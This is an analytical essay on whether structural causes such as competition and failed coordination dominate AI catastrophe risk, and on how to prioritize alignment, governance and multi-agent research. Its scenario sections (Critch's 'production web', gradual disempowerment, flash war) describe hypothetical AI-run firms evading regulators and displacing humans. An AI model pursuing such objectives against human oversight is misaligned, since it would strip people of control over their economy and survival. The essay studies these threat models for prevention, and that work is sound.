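# What to Prioritize if Structural Causes Dominate the Risk of AI Catastrophe

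## What it means to say that structural causes dominate AI risk

The gravest concern in artificial intelligence (AI) safety is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Research on catastrophe has mostly dealt with two dangers. Someone might use a powerful AI system against other people, or the system itself might pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it. Some researchers think the larger danger comes from competition between companies and states, which gives each a reason to hand more work and decisions to AI because its rivals are doing the same. In their view, a long series of individually sensible choices could end in disaster even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. Work on making each system obey its owner could therefore succeed and still leave most of the danger.

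### Accidents, misuse and structure

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the law and security website Lawfare. It criticizes the habit of sorting every AI risk into either misuse or accident. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as with a faked video that disrupts an election or a small drone that finds its own target. Accident risk is the possibility that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

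Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident capture only the last link in the chain of causes. Analysts who think in terms of misuse look for ways to stop a malicious person, and those who think in terms of accidents look for a more careful engineer. Both try to change one agent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to situations in which this would leave the risk about the same, because the incentives would push the next agent into the same act. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. Structural risk, in this sense, arises mainly from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from any one actor's malice or error. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at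 all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

The influence runs in two directions. In one direction, AI can change the environment in which people make decisions. In 2019, the example analysts had worked out in most detail was nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. By improving how data is collected and processed, AI might let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them first. A government that fears this has reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. This could happen without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is.

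The environment also shapes how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

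Legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve competitive pressure within a country by setting rules that bind every competitor, but no authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defense official Bob Work, who knew well how accident-prone autonomous weapons could be. He still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

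### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Two years later, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the idea a more mechanical form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). A RAAP is a process that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps, and "multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist at once, rather than a single dominant one. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that if you wanted to keep just one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group not to go.

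He suspects the same is true of some routes to an AI catastrophe, where aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not be enough, and could even be harder than changing the structure around it. The restaurant example makes changing the structure look easier than it is, because rival states cannot change their plans in a minute as friends on a pavement can.

According to Critch, a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on course. In a market, the loop is competitive pressure. Firms that produce more slowly lose ground, whatever the reason, so a company that keeps higher safety standards than its rivals may fall behind and be replaced by them. Such processes need not be harmful. Critch endorses a proposal for a market in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, because that competition would protect the public.

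His main example of a harmful one is a story he calls the "production web". Technology companies sell software that can analyze a firm's finances, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms that don't automate their management fall behind. The mostly automated firms trade with one another faster than any human firm can. They start with materials, construction and utilities, and then add robotic factories that can build almost anything. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so no one can show in court that consumers have suffered harm. The firms move to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing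 objectives at odds with human survival, the facilities are well defended and human life depends on them. Resources that people need to survive, including arable land, drinking water and oxygen, slowly run out.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the new firms, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Critch describes the cause in two ways that he considers complementary. One is the combined behavior of many agents, which could be remedied by giving each agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside. The other is the pressure to produce, which could be remedied by lowering that pressure and creating more cooperative ways for firms to deal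 with each other. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. Other researchers dispute whether the story is about structure or simply about misaligned AI, since the firms' software ends up with objectives that nobody chose.

### How institutions could stop needing people

The production web is a fictional scenario that depends on one market. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* for why something like it might happen across a whole society. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

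They begin by asking why large institutions serve people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, since people vote, strike, boycott firms and choose what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that institutions have never been able to run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of economic output, and for more than a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labor. Companies supply the coffee that consumers want because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because somebody needs their work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

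Earlier technologies automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved into more complex jobs. AI might in time do the complex jobs as well. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would then have to compete with firms that did not. Expectation alone can speed the change. If employers and students believe that machines will soon do a certain kind of work, they stop investing in the skill, and the resulting shortage makes the machines more necessary. As wages shrink, households lose their main claim on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in economic decisions. In their severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable.

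The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas and customs compete and spread, and some of them harm the people who hold them. But an ideology has always needed living followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems come to write, pass on and consume most cultural material. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it interested Kulveit and colleagues as a cultural pattern that survived because machines reproduced it easily.

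Finally, states have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to obey. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, are at least a partial precedent for states that depend less on their people. They tend to be more autonomous from their citizens, who pay little tax and take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same comparison to governments that would draw most of their revenue from AI capital. It goes too far in listing Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but the mechanism requires only that a government can ignore the people it governs, whether or not they are poor.

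Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these three systems will check each other, with the state regulating the market and public opinion restraining the state. One system's influence on another doesn't necessarily favor human welfare. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also shift the burden to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, that would solve the economic problem, but citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it, and the state would gain leverage over them just as it needed them less. The same incentives to adopt AI also act on companies, governments and individuals at the same time, so there may be no unaffected system left to check the others. Society could drift away from human interests in this way without any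 AI system scheming or disobeying its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues propose some countermeasures but emphasize that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

The case rests on mechanisms and analogies, and the oil states are an imperfect analogy because they still employ human soldiers and clerks. It also depends on AI getting much better, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios of this kind all assume uninterrupted technical progress. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats the problem as potentially very important but lists serious doubts. Capable AI might help people avoid it, the loss of influence might fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and some versions, in which benevolent systems manage a happy society, could even look like a utopia.

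If the process starts, it may do so before any machine fully replaces a person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably first lose ground to teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their output departs from what people working alone would have valued, important work will start to move away from those values while humans are still doing part of it.

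### The premise and how to count

The structural view is the claim that structural risk makes up most of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) puts numbers on a similar claim. He gives a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with general human-level ability and dies out as a result. He gives an additional 50 percent to a slower path, in which people survive that moment but gradually cede the economy to machines. The slower path therefore makes up about 59 percent of his 85 percent total. These are one researcher's personal estimates, far gloomier than many, and he offers no calculation behind them. He argues that better control of AI would not remove the slower path, because he expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate a machine economy that replaces humanity, and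 an obedient AI would obey them too. That is in slight tension with the idea that nobody's bad intentions are to blame.

The total also depends on how cases are counted. Critch explained in the comments under his post that if people lose control of a system and it then kills them through an automated economy, he counts the case as loss of control. But the company might have released the system too early because of competition. Someone who counted by underlying cause could move part of the 35 percent into the structural category, and could equally move some of Critch's willing successors out of that category.

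*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective that can be useful for understanding any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger is structural before defining which cases count. The post accepts defining structural risks as those in which structural causes matter most, provided the definition is stated and its vague edges are accepted. Critch's example of a "flash war" shows how vague those edges are. Two hostile countries set up systems that detect an attack and retaliate at once, one system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Either a more reliable detector or less distrust between the countries would have prevented the war.

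Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks more narrowly. It separates them from misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and limits them to harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough for people, in principle, to have plenty of time to respond. That definition includes gradual disempowerment but excludes a flash war. The broader sense is the relevant one for the structural view. In that sense, a catastrophe, fast or slow, is structural when its main cause is the incentives and relations among actors, even if error or ill will also played a part.

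### Four kinds of work

One way to try to reduce the risk is single-system alignment, which aims to get one AI system to do what its user or developer wants. Critch calls this "single/single" alignment because it involves one machine and one human principal, the person or organization the machine acts for. An example is amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's name for a group of techniques meant for tasks too hard for a human to judge unaided. In one of them, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge uses the criticism to decide which answer to reward.

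Governance means the laws, institutions and company rules that determine how AI is built and used. An example would be a law that requires a human to make certain critical decisions, such as those in a court or ministry.

A coordination mechanism is an arrangement that lets rivals hold back together, such as a treaty, a shared standard, an audit or a binding commitment. It may overlap with governance, but its particular purpose is to assure each party that restraint will not simply give the others an advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They write that such agreements require a common definition of the problem, consensus on where the limits lie, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish violators. In a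 modest example from AI, the leaders of the United States and China affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement meets the first requirement and perhaps the second.

Multi-agent research studies how several AI systems behave together, whether they serve the same principal or different ones, and how to make that behavior safe. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, researchers let programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment and watch whether they form alliances, develop a common language, or exhaust a resource they all need. Critch complained in 2021 that hardly anyone thinking technically about such group behavior was also thinking about existential risk. He named one paper that addressed both, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", by Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind.

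## How a share of the risk becomes a priority

Even if the structural view is correct and most of the danger comes from competition and failed coordination, a foundation with another million dollars to give, or a graduate choosing a first job in AI safety, still needs to know how much one more dollar or year of work would reduce the risk. Extra work on some very large problems achieves almost nothing.

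Economists call the benefit of one more unit of effort its marginal value. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) explains how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, uses the idea in global health. It gives the example of a donor choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in the region, while cancer killed about 7,400 in all high-income countries. Preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The donor should therefore start with malaria, fund the cheapest opportunities first, and continue until the next dollar would save no more lives there than if spent on cancer. The donor may end up funding both. If the drugs cost thousands of dollars per child, malaria might not come first despite its higher death toll.

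Often nobody knows what an additional dollar would achieve, especially in a new field. Oehlsen's organization then falls back on three proxies. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention it already receives. Tractability is whether extra effort can make headway, and Oehlsen calls it the hardest of the three to judge because many causes fall into a vague middle range.

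80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the proxies so that their product is the good done per extra person. Importance is the good done by solving the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness matters because doubling a field of ten people takes ten more people, while doubling a field of 10,000 takes another 10,000. Ageing shows why one needs all three. It causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and very few institutes try to prevent it, but many scientists think prevention is extremely hard, which counts heavily against working on it now.

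A claim that most of the risk is structural is a claim about importance. It leaves the other two terms open.

### A model with two steps

A small model shows the gap. Its starting numbers are only illustrative and don't come from any forecast or published estimate. Let *a* be the chance that powerful AI systems do what their principals intend. Let *c* be the chance that, if they do, the interactions among all those principals and systems avoid catastrophe. A good outcome requires both, so its chance is *a* × *c*.

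If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is 0.45 and the total risk is 0.55. Alignment failure contributes 0.10 to that risk. Structural failure contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or about 82 percent of the total, so the structural view holds by a wide margin.

Now suppose that a unit of effort raises either chance by one percentage point. Raising *a* to 0.91 increases the chance of the good outcome by 0.005, and raising *c* to 0.51 increases it by 0.009. Effort on coordination is then 1.8 times as effective as effort on alignment, which is a modest advantage. If a unit of effort raised the chance of alignment by two points instead of one, the gain would be 0.010, and alignment would be the better choice even though 82 percent of the risk is structural.

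Suppose instead that a unit of effort cuts the chance of either failure by a tenth of its current value. Alignment failure falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and the gain is again 0.005. Coordination failure falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the gain is 0.045, nine times as much. The starting chances are the same in both calculations, and only the assumed effect of a unit of effort has changed.

There is a case for the proportional version. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that works on the long-term future, uses a model of the same form to compare surviving this century with making the future good afterwards. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future is expected to reach 10 percent of its best feasible value, raising the second figure by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising the first by one point. Closing one percent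 of the gap between the second figure and 100 percent is worth 36 times as much as closing one percent of the same gap for the first. Forethought prefers the proportional version, and 80,000 Hours also defines tractability by the fraction of a problem solved.

But the ninefold advantage in the AI example assumes that the same budget removes the same fraction of both problems, and that assumption is in dispute. If the budget that removes a tenth of alignment failure removes only a hundredth of coordination failure, the gains are 0.005 for alignment and 0.0045 for coordination, so alignment is slightly ahead again. Forethought itself guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel.

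The 80,000 Hours scoring system, in which every two points stand for a factor of ten, gives a sense of how much an 82 percent share matters. In the model, solving coordination completely would add 0.45 to the chance of a good outcome. Solving alignment completely would add only 0.05, because half of the cases it rescued would then fail at the second step. This ninefold difference comes to about 1.9 points. 80,000 Hours claims reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, and treats a gap of three or fewer as a close call. For importance alone to produce a four-point gap, solving coordination would have to add a hundred times as much as solving alignment.

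Critch's personal estimates are more pessimistic but show the same pattern. He puts the risk at 35 percent for early loss of control and 50 percent for the slower economic path, so *a* is 0.65 and *c* is about 0.23. A point of coordination is then worth 2.8 times a point of alignment, and completely solving alignment would lower the total risk only from 85 to 77 percent. Alignment would still be the better priority if a point of it took a third as much effort as a point of coordination.

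### When progress on one step changes the other

All of this assumes that *c* stays fixed while *a* improves, which few people on either side of the argument believe. Reliable AI systems might help rival companies or governments check that the others are keeping an agreement. They might also encourage everyone to deploy faster and hand more over to AI, a pattern called risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure has made each step safer or cheaper.

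To allow for this, let *c* depend on *a*, and let *c′(a)* be the number of points coordination changes when alignment improves by one point. The value of alignment work per unit of *a* is then *c* + *a* × *c′(a)*. If *c′* is 0.8, the value is 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22, which is more than the 0.9 from working on *c* directly. If *c′* is –0.6, the value is 0.5 – 0.54 = –0.04, so progress on alignment makes catastrophe slightly more likely. If *c′* stayed constant until alignment was perfect, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 0.45 to 0.58 in the first case and fall to 0.44 in the second. A point of alignment is worth as much as a point of coordination when *c′* is about 0.44, and does net harm when *c′* is below about –0.56.

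| What a unit of effort does | Gain through alignment | Gain through coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one point, with no effect on the other step | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Removes a tenth of the remaining failure | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Buys one point, and alignment helps coordination (*c′* = 0.8) | 0.0122 | 0.009 |
| Buys one point, and alignment harms coordination (*c′* = –0.6) | –0.0004 | 0.009 |

Much of the disagreement among people who accept the structural premise is about the sign of *c′*. Someone who thinks aligned systems mainly give competitors more confidence to race will want to move people out of alignment, even if the work is easy and successful. Someone who thinks aligned systems make agreements possible will want more alignment work, even though most of the risk lies elsewhere. Other disputes are about how much effort progress takes. It is unclear whether another hundred people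 could influence a treaty or a regulator as much as they could advance a research problem. The effort also depends on who does the work, since a machine-learning engineer and a diplomat would need different amounts of it to improve coordination equally.

Coordination can also affect technical safety, since pressure from rivals can make a system technically less safe, as it did with Uber's disabled brake. If every point gained in coordination also raised *a* by a fifth of a point, the value of working on coordination would rise from 0.9 to 1.0.

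Good alignment and good coordination probably occur together, which lowers the value of work on survival. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the future reaches 19 percent of its potential. In the badly run world, the risk is 38 percent and the future reaches 1 percent. If someone's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world, where survival is worth much less. In this example, work on survival is therefore only about a fifth as valuable as it would seem from the average risk and average future of the two worlds.

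The same reasoning applies to *a* and *c*. Suppose that *a* would be 0.98 and *c* 0.8 with careful companies and governments, that they would be 0.82 and 0.2 with reckless ones, and that the two cases are equally likely. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.5. Removing a tenth of alignment failure now gains 0.0026, about half the earlier figure, because it mostly prevents failures in the reckless case, where coordination usually fails anyway. Removing a tenth of coordination failure gains 0.0426, almost as much as before. Forethought concedes that the correlation could be negative for some causes of risk, but considers this debatable.

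### Causes that overlap

The model also has only one date, whereas gradual disempowerment might take decades and leave time to act later. It treats every outcome as either good or catastrophic, so it assigns no value to turning a severe loss of human influence into a mild one. It also assumes that effort produces smooth progress, but an agreement that binds every major developer except one may reduce the risk very little until the last one signs. 80,000 Hours deals with such cases by counting a 10 percent chance of solving the whole problem as equal to a certain 10 percent reduction, which works if the chance can be estimated. It thinks returns usually diminish as a field grows, so neglected problems score well in its framework. The forum essay *Against neglectedness* contends that this framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

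The model's most important simplification is that either failure alone can cause disaster. Each catastrophe in the model has one cause, so the shares add up to 100 percent. Many disasters have several necessary causes, and their shares do not add up to 100 percent.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Their population attributable fraction is the proportion by which a disease would fall if everyone had the same risk as people not exposed to a given cause. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) pointed out that fractions calculated for one cause at a time usually sum to more than 100 percent. A heart attack may need both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, in which case preventing either would have prevented the attack, so it counts in full toward both. Later methods, such as the one in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using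 Aggregate Data*, avoid this by giving combinations of causes weights that sum to 100 percent. A similar count for AI would need a separate entry for catastrophes that require both misaligned systems and failed coordination.

Levine's other warnings also apply to structural causes. A broader definition of a cause tends to produce a larger fraction. One could report that being older than 15 accounts for 100 percent of breast cancer, but this would explain nothing about the disease. "Structural causes" can likewise be broadened to cover every case in which someone was rushed. A large fraction also doesn't set a priority until someone specifies an intervention. Eliminating obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality very differently from eliminating it through liposuction, though the attributable fraction is the same. Similarly, the danger that remains after the race between AI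 developers ends would depend on whether governments ended it with a treaty or one developer ended it by crushing the others. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends the more useful question of how much an effort to change actors' incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other interventions.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the point about overlap in 2021, when he compared Critch's production web with Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In both stories, competition pushes well-meaning people to hand control to AI systems step by step, and Christiano acknowledged that the two were similar in many ways. Shah observed that Critch had framed his story mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano had framed his as a failure of alignment. Shah found both stories reasonably plausible, but he thought each needed both failures.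 If people fixed either failure, or made it much less severe, the story would no longer be very plausible.

If Shah is right, the arithmetic changes. Suppose the chances of alignment failure and coordination failure are still 0.10 and 0.50, but the two are independent and catastrophe requires both. The risk is then 0.05, and each failure accounts for all of it, because preventing either would prevent the catastrophe. Cutting the chance of alignment failure by one percentage point now saves 0.005, while cutting the chance of coordination failure by one point saves only 0.001. Cutting either by a tenth of its probability saves 0.005. Some possible catastrophes probably need both failures and others only one, but nobody knows the mixture.

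In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use this kind of model, in which extinction happens only if prevention, response and resilience all fail. The probability of extinction is the product of the three probabilities of failure, so halving any of them halves the total. They therefore advise asking which probability one can halve most often for the money, and they warn that the most worrying risk is not always the most valuable one to work on. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, there may be little anyone could do to keep the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on detecting asteroids beforehand and securing food supplies. A donor who was convinced that rivalry between states could not be softened would have a similar reason to work on something else, however much of the danger that rivalry caused. Cotton-Barratt,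 Daniel and Sandberg expect diminishing returns to favor spreading a large budget across all the defenses. They leave open whether it is better at the margin to reduce specific risks or the underlying conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken every defense.

Shah thought both fixes were needed, but he guessed that, other things equal, an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment, meaning getting a system to try to do what its user wants. He limited the claim to technical research and did not estimate the size of the difference. His guess was also about 2021, and the best use of an additional researcher can change as people and money move.

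He thought that, for any particular person, the choice mattered much less than which topic interested them more. The scores from 80,000 Hours make this plausible. 80,000 Hours adjusts for personal fit by zero to four points, a hundredfold range, while the 82 percent share was worth 1.9 points in the model. It also reports that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Fit matters much less to a foundation, which can hire or fund people who already have the right skills. Fit is also easy to misjudge. 80,000 Hours warns that people tend to underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about a problem they have never worked on.

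## The case for moving effort to governance, coordination and multi-agent research

Andrew Critch came to the opposite conclusion from Shah. He thinks a technical researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe will usually do more good by working on problems that arise among many companies, governments and machines than by making single systems more obedient. He laid the groundwork in a 2020 forum post, *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, where he scored ten established fields by how much they might help humanity survive. Preference learning, which teaches machines what people want and is central to alignment research, tied for last.

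### Alignment and existential safety

Critch distinguishes alignment from AI existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction or worse. He says about half of his motivation for writing the post was the worry that progress on alignment will not be enough to achieve existential safety. He considers both goals useful but says neither can replace the other.

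Critch agrees that getting one system to serve one person is a sensible first step toward the larger goal, but he objects to researchers postponing the later steps. Most people in AI used to postpone safety in the same way, building capable systems first and expecting to make them safe for users afterwards. In 2011 Critch became convinced that deep learning would take off and create an urgent need for alignment work, which other AI researchers considered too soon to think about. By 2020 he thought alignment researchers were making the same mistake about what he called "AI civility", the ability of AI systems to fit into a society. His being right about deep learning is a reason to take this later view seriously, though it doesn't show that the view is correct.

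Critch also asks readers to suppose that people hand tasks to AI systems a million times, and that any one of those tasks could end in catastrophe. To be just 55 percent sure that none of them does, people need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one. A million is a modest number for a world of eight billion people. Critch argues from this that researchers need to understand delegation and interaction in general, because society will repeat them so often. But the calculation is also a reason to make each system extremely reliable. Whether an outside researcher should help with that depends on who else will do it.

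### Ten fields and two sets of scores

Critch scored each field on its helpfulness, its neglect, and how much it would teach someone who cares about extinction. The helpfulness score accounts for how other people are likely to use the results, so a field can score badly even if its researchers succeed. He described the scores as entirely subjective and said he had deferred to almost nobody in choosing them.

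A reader later posted different scores in the comments, estimating neglect as of 2022, and admitted making them up on the spot. The table shows both sets of helpfulness scores out of ten and Critch's neglect scores.

| Field | What its researchers do | Critch's helpfulness score | Commenter's helpfulness score | Critch's neglect score for 2020, and forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and firms answerable for what AI does | 8 | 6 | 7, then 5 |
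| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 9 | 6, then 2 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to model and make group decisions | 7 | 3 | 5, then 4 |
| Fairness | Constrain systems to decide fairly, on various definitions | 6 | 2 | 3, then 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design the ways people and machines deal with each other | 6 | 1 | 4, then 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | Stop a system doing collateral damage as it pursues a task | 4 | 7 | 5, then 4 |
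| Agent foundations | Develop the basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 5 | 8, then 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | 2 | 1 | 4, then 0 |
| Preference learning | Infer what people want in a form a machine can act on | 1 | 8 | 1, then 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Keep systems reliable when circumstances change | 1 | 2 | 3, then 1 |

Developers use preference learning when they ask people which of two answers is better and train a chatbot to give the kind people choose. Critch accepts that it works, but he thinks advertisers and consumer technology companies want it so much that they will use it mostly to sell things. He also thinks that progress on it, as on robustness, mainly brings release dates forward, which leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties.

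Accountability scores high because technology companies had less oversight than drug companies. A pharmaceutical company needs certification before it may develop synthetic viruses, and it must follow standard safety procedures and admit outside auditors. In 2020 a technology company could build almost any algorithm in a private laboratory without such rules, even one that threatened the public simply by existing. Some machine-learning researchers were already uncomfortable with systems whose workings they couldn't see. Critch hoped that studying accountability would make them equally uncomfortable with companies whose workings the public couldn't see. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has since begun to place duties on developers of the most powerful models.

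Critch's argument for computational social choice assumes that alignment has succeeded. Companies would then face strong economic and political pressure to sell well-aligned AI widely. Millions of people and firms would become more capable at once, and society would become too fast and complicated for humans to monitor. Critch concludes that algorithms would have to help hold other algorithms to account, and that people need to work out beforehand which rules those algorithms should enforce. He calls a broadly acceptable set of such rules the "algorithmic social contract", a phrase from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. He opposes leaving this work to future AI because people who had never studied the question couldn't check whether the answers were reasonable. He concedes that social choice theory is nowhere near ready, and recommends a paper by Seth Baum that warns against treating it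 as a complete solution.

Interpretability is the eight-point field closest to ordinary alignment research. It helps developers avoid misjudging their own systems, but Critch suspects that its most important use may be between rivals. If two countries depend on AI systems that neither can inspect, they will find it hard to trust an agreement with each other. Game theorists have studied an idealized version of this problem, in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But a program can follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that you will cooperate with me", and two programs with that rule cooperate. Critch proved a version of this result for programs with limited computing power. Real companies are much harder to read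 than short programs, and nobody can yet derive such proofs from a large neural network.

### Why multi-agent learning scores so low

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, even though it trains many systems together and would seem worth studying if the danger comes from their interactions. He expects its main users to be companies deploying fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger the people around them.

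Even its most promising branch worries him. Some researchers train agents separately, give them competing goals, and look for ways to make them cooperate anyway. Success might prevent different owners' fleets of agents from fighting and harming bystanders. It might also teach machines to cooperate so much better with each other than with people that people are gradually excluded, as in the production web, where the automated firms cooperate well with one another.

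Critch scores the work 6 for educational value because it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave. This explains why he seemed to change his mind in 2021, when he recommended multi-agent learning to people worried about extinction. He described it as a place to begin thinking and learning. Funding the field in general would do little good on his scores, but funding a student who learns its methods and then applies them to protecting outsiders might do much more.

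Side-effect minimization comes closer to the danger Critch has in mind. If two countries on the same ocean each release a chemical that is harmless by itself, and the two combine into a poison, neither country has caused the harm alone. Critch thinks legal systems are better at punishing harm when one party is responsible, so companies will fix the damage their products do individually and neglect the damage that several products do together. He gave the field a score of only 4 because most of its researchers were studying accidents caused by a single machine.

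The commenter's scores differ from Critch's by three points on average. The widest gap is on preference learning, which Critch scores 1 and the commenter scores 8. Human-robot interaction falls from 6 to 1, and social choice and fairness each lose four points. The commenter had read the post closely and called it excellent, so the two are unlikely to disagree about what these fields contain. They probably differ on how likely a single system is to pursue something nobody wanted, and on whether companies will prevent that without help. Rohin Shah reached much the same diagnosis when he summarized the post for his newsletter. He agreed with Critch that companies have strong incentives to align their systems, but was much more optimistic that ordinary governance could handle the rest.

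Each set of scores records one person's intuitions, so neither is evidence in the usual sense. But someone unsure which view is right can look for fields that score well on both. Interpretability scores 8 and 9, and accountability scores 8 and 6. Both people put multi-agent learning near the bottom. Critch expected interpretability to become much less neglected by 2030, because companies would need it to develop products, and said he might lose enthusiasm for it if most of the work served commercial or military ends.

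### Making a future rule hard to refuse

The higher scores are all based on a theory about how technical research affects politics. Critch uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on companies to make AI produce or avoid some large-scale effect. People might demand, for example, that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. A company that meets such a demand also shows that other companies could.

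Lawmakers and professional bodies are reluctant to require something that looks technically impossible, so a company that dislikes a proposed rule can reply that nobody knows how to comply. That reply is believable, and may even be true, if the necessary methods are ten years of research away. It is weaker if they are one year away, and weaker still if researchers have already published them. A computer scientist who anticipates the demand for such methods and starts publishing solutions early can remove that excuse before anyone uses it. Critch regards this as the most important work a computer scientist can do for existential safety, and he urges researchers to look 10 to 30 years ahead. He adds that they mustn't exaggerate how good their solutions are, because that would damage the trust on which the approach depends.

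Suppose a government wanted every automated company to explain, on request, why it had bought a piece of farmland. A human manager could answer, but a chain of AI systems that had negotiated the purchase in seconds might leave nothing a regulator could follow, and the company could say that an explanation was impossible. The government would be in a stronger position to demand one if interpretability researchers had already shown how to extract it.

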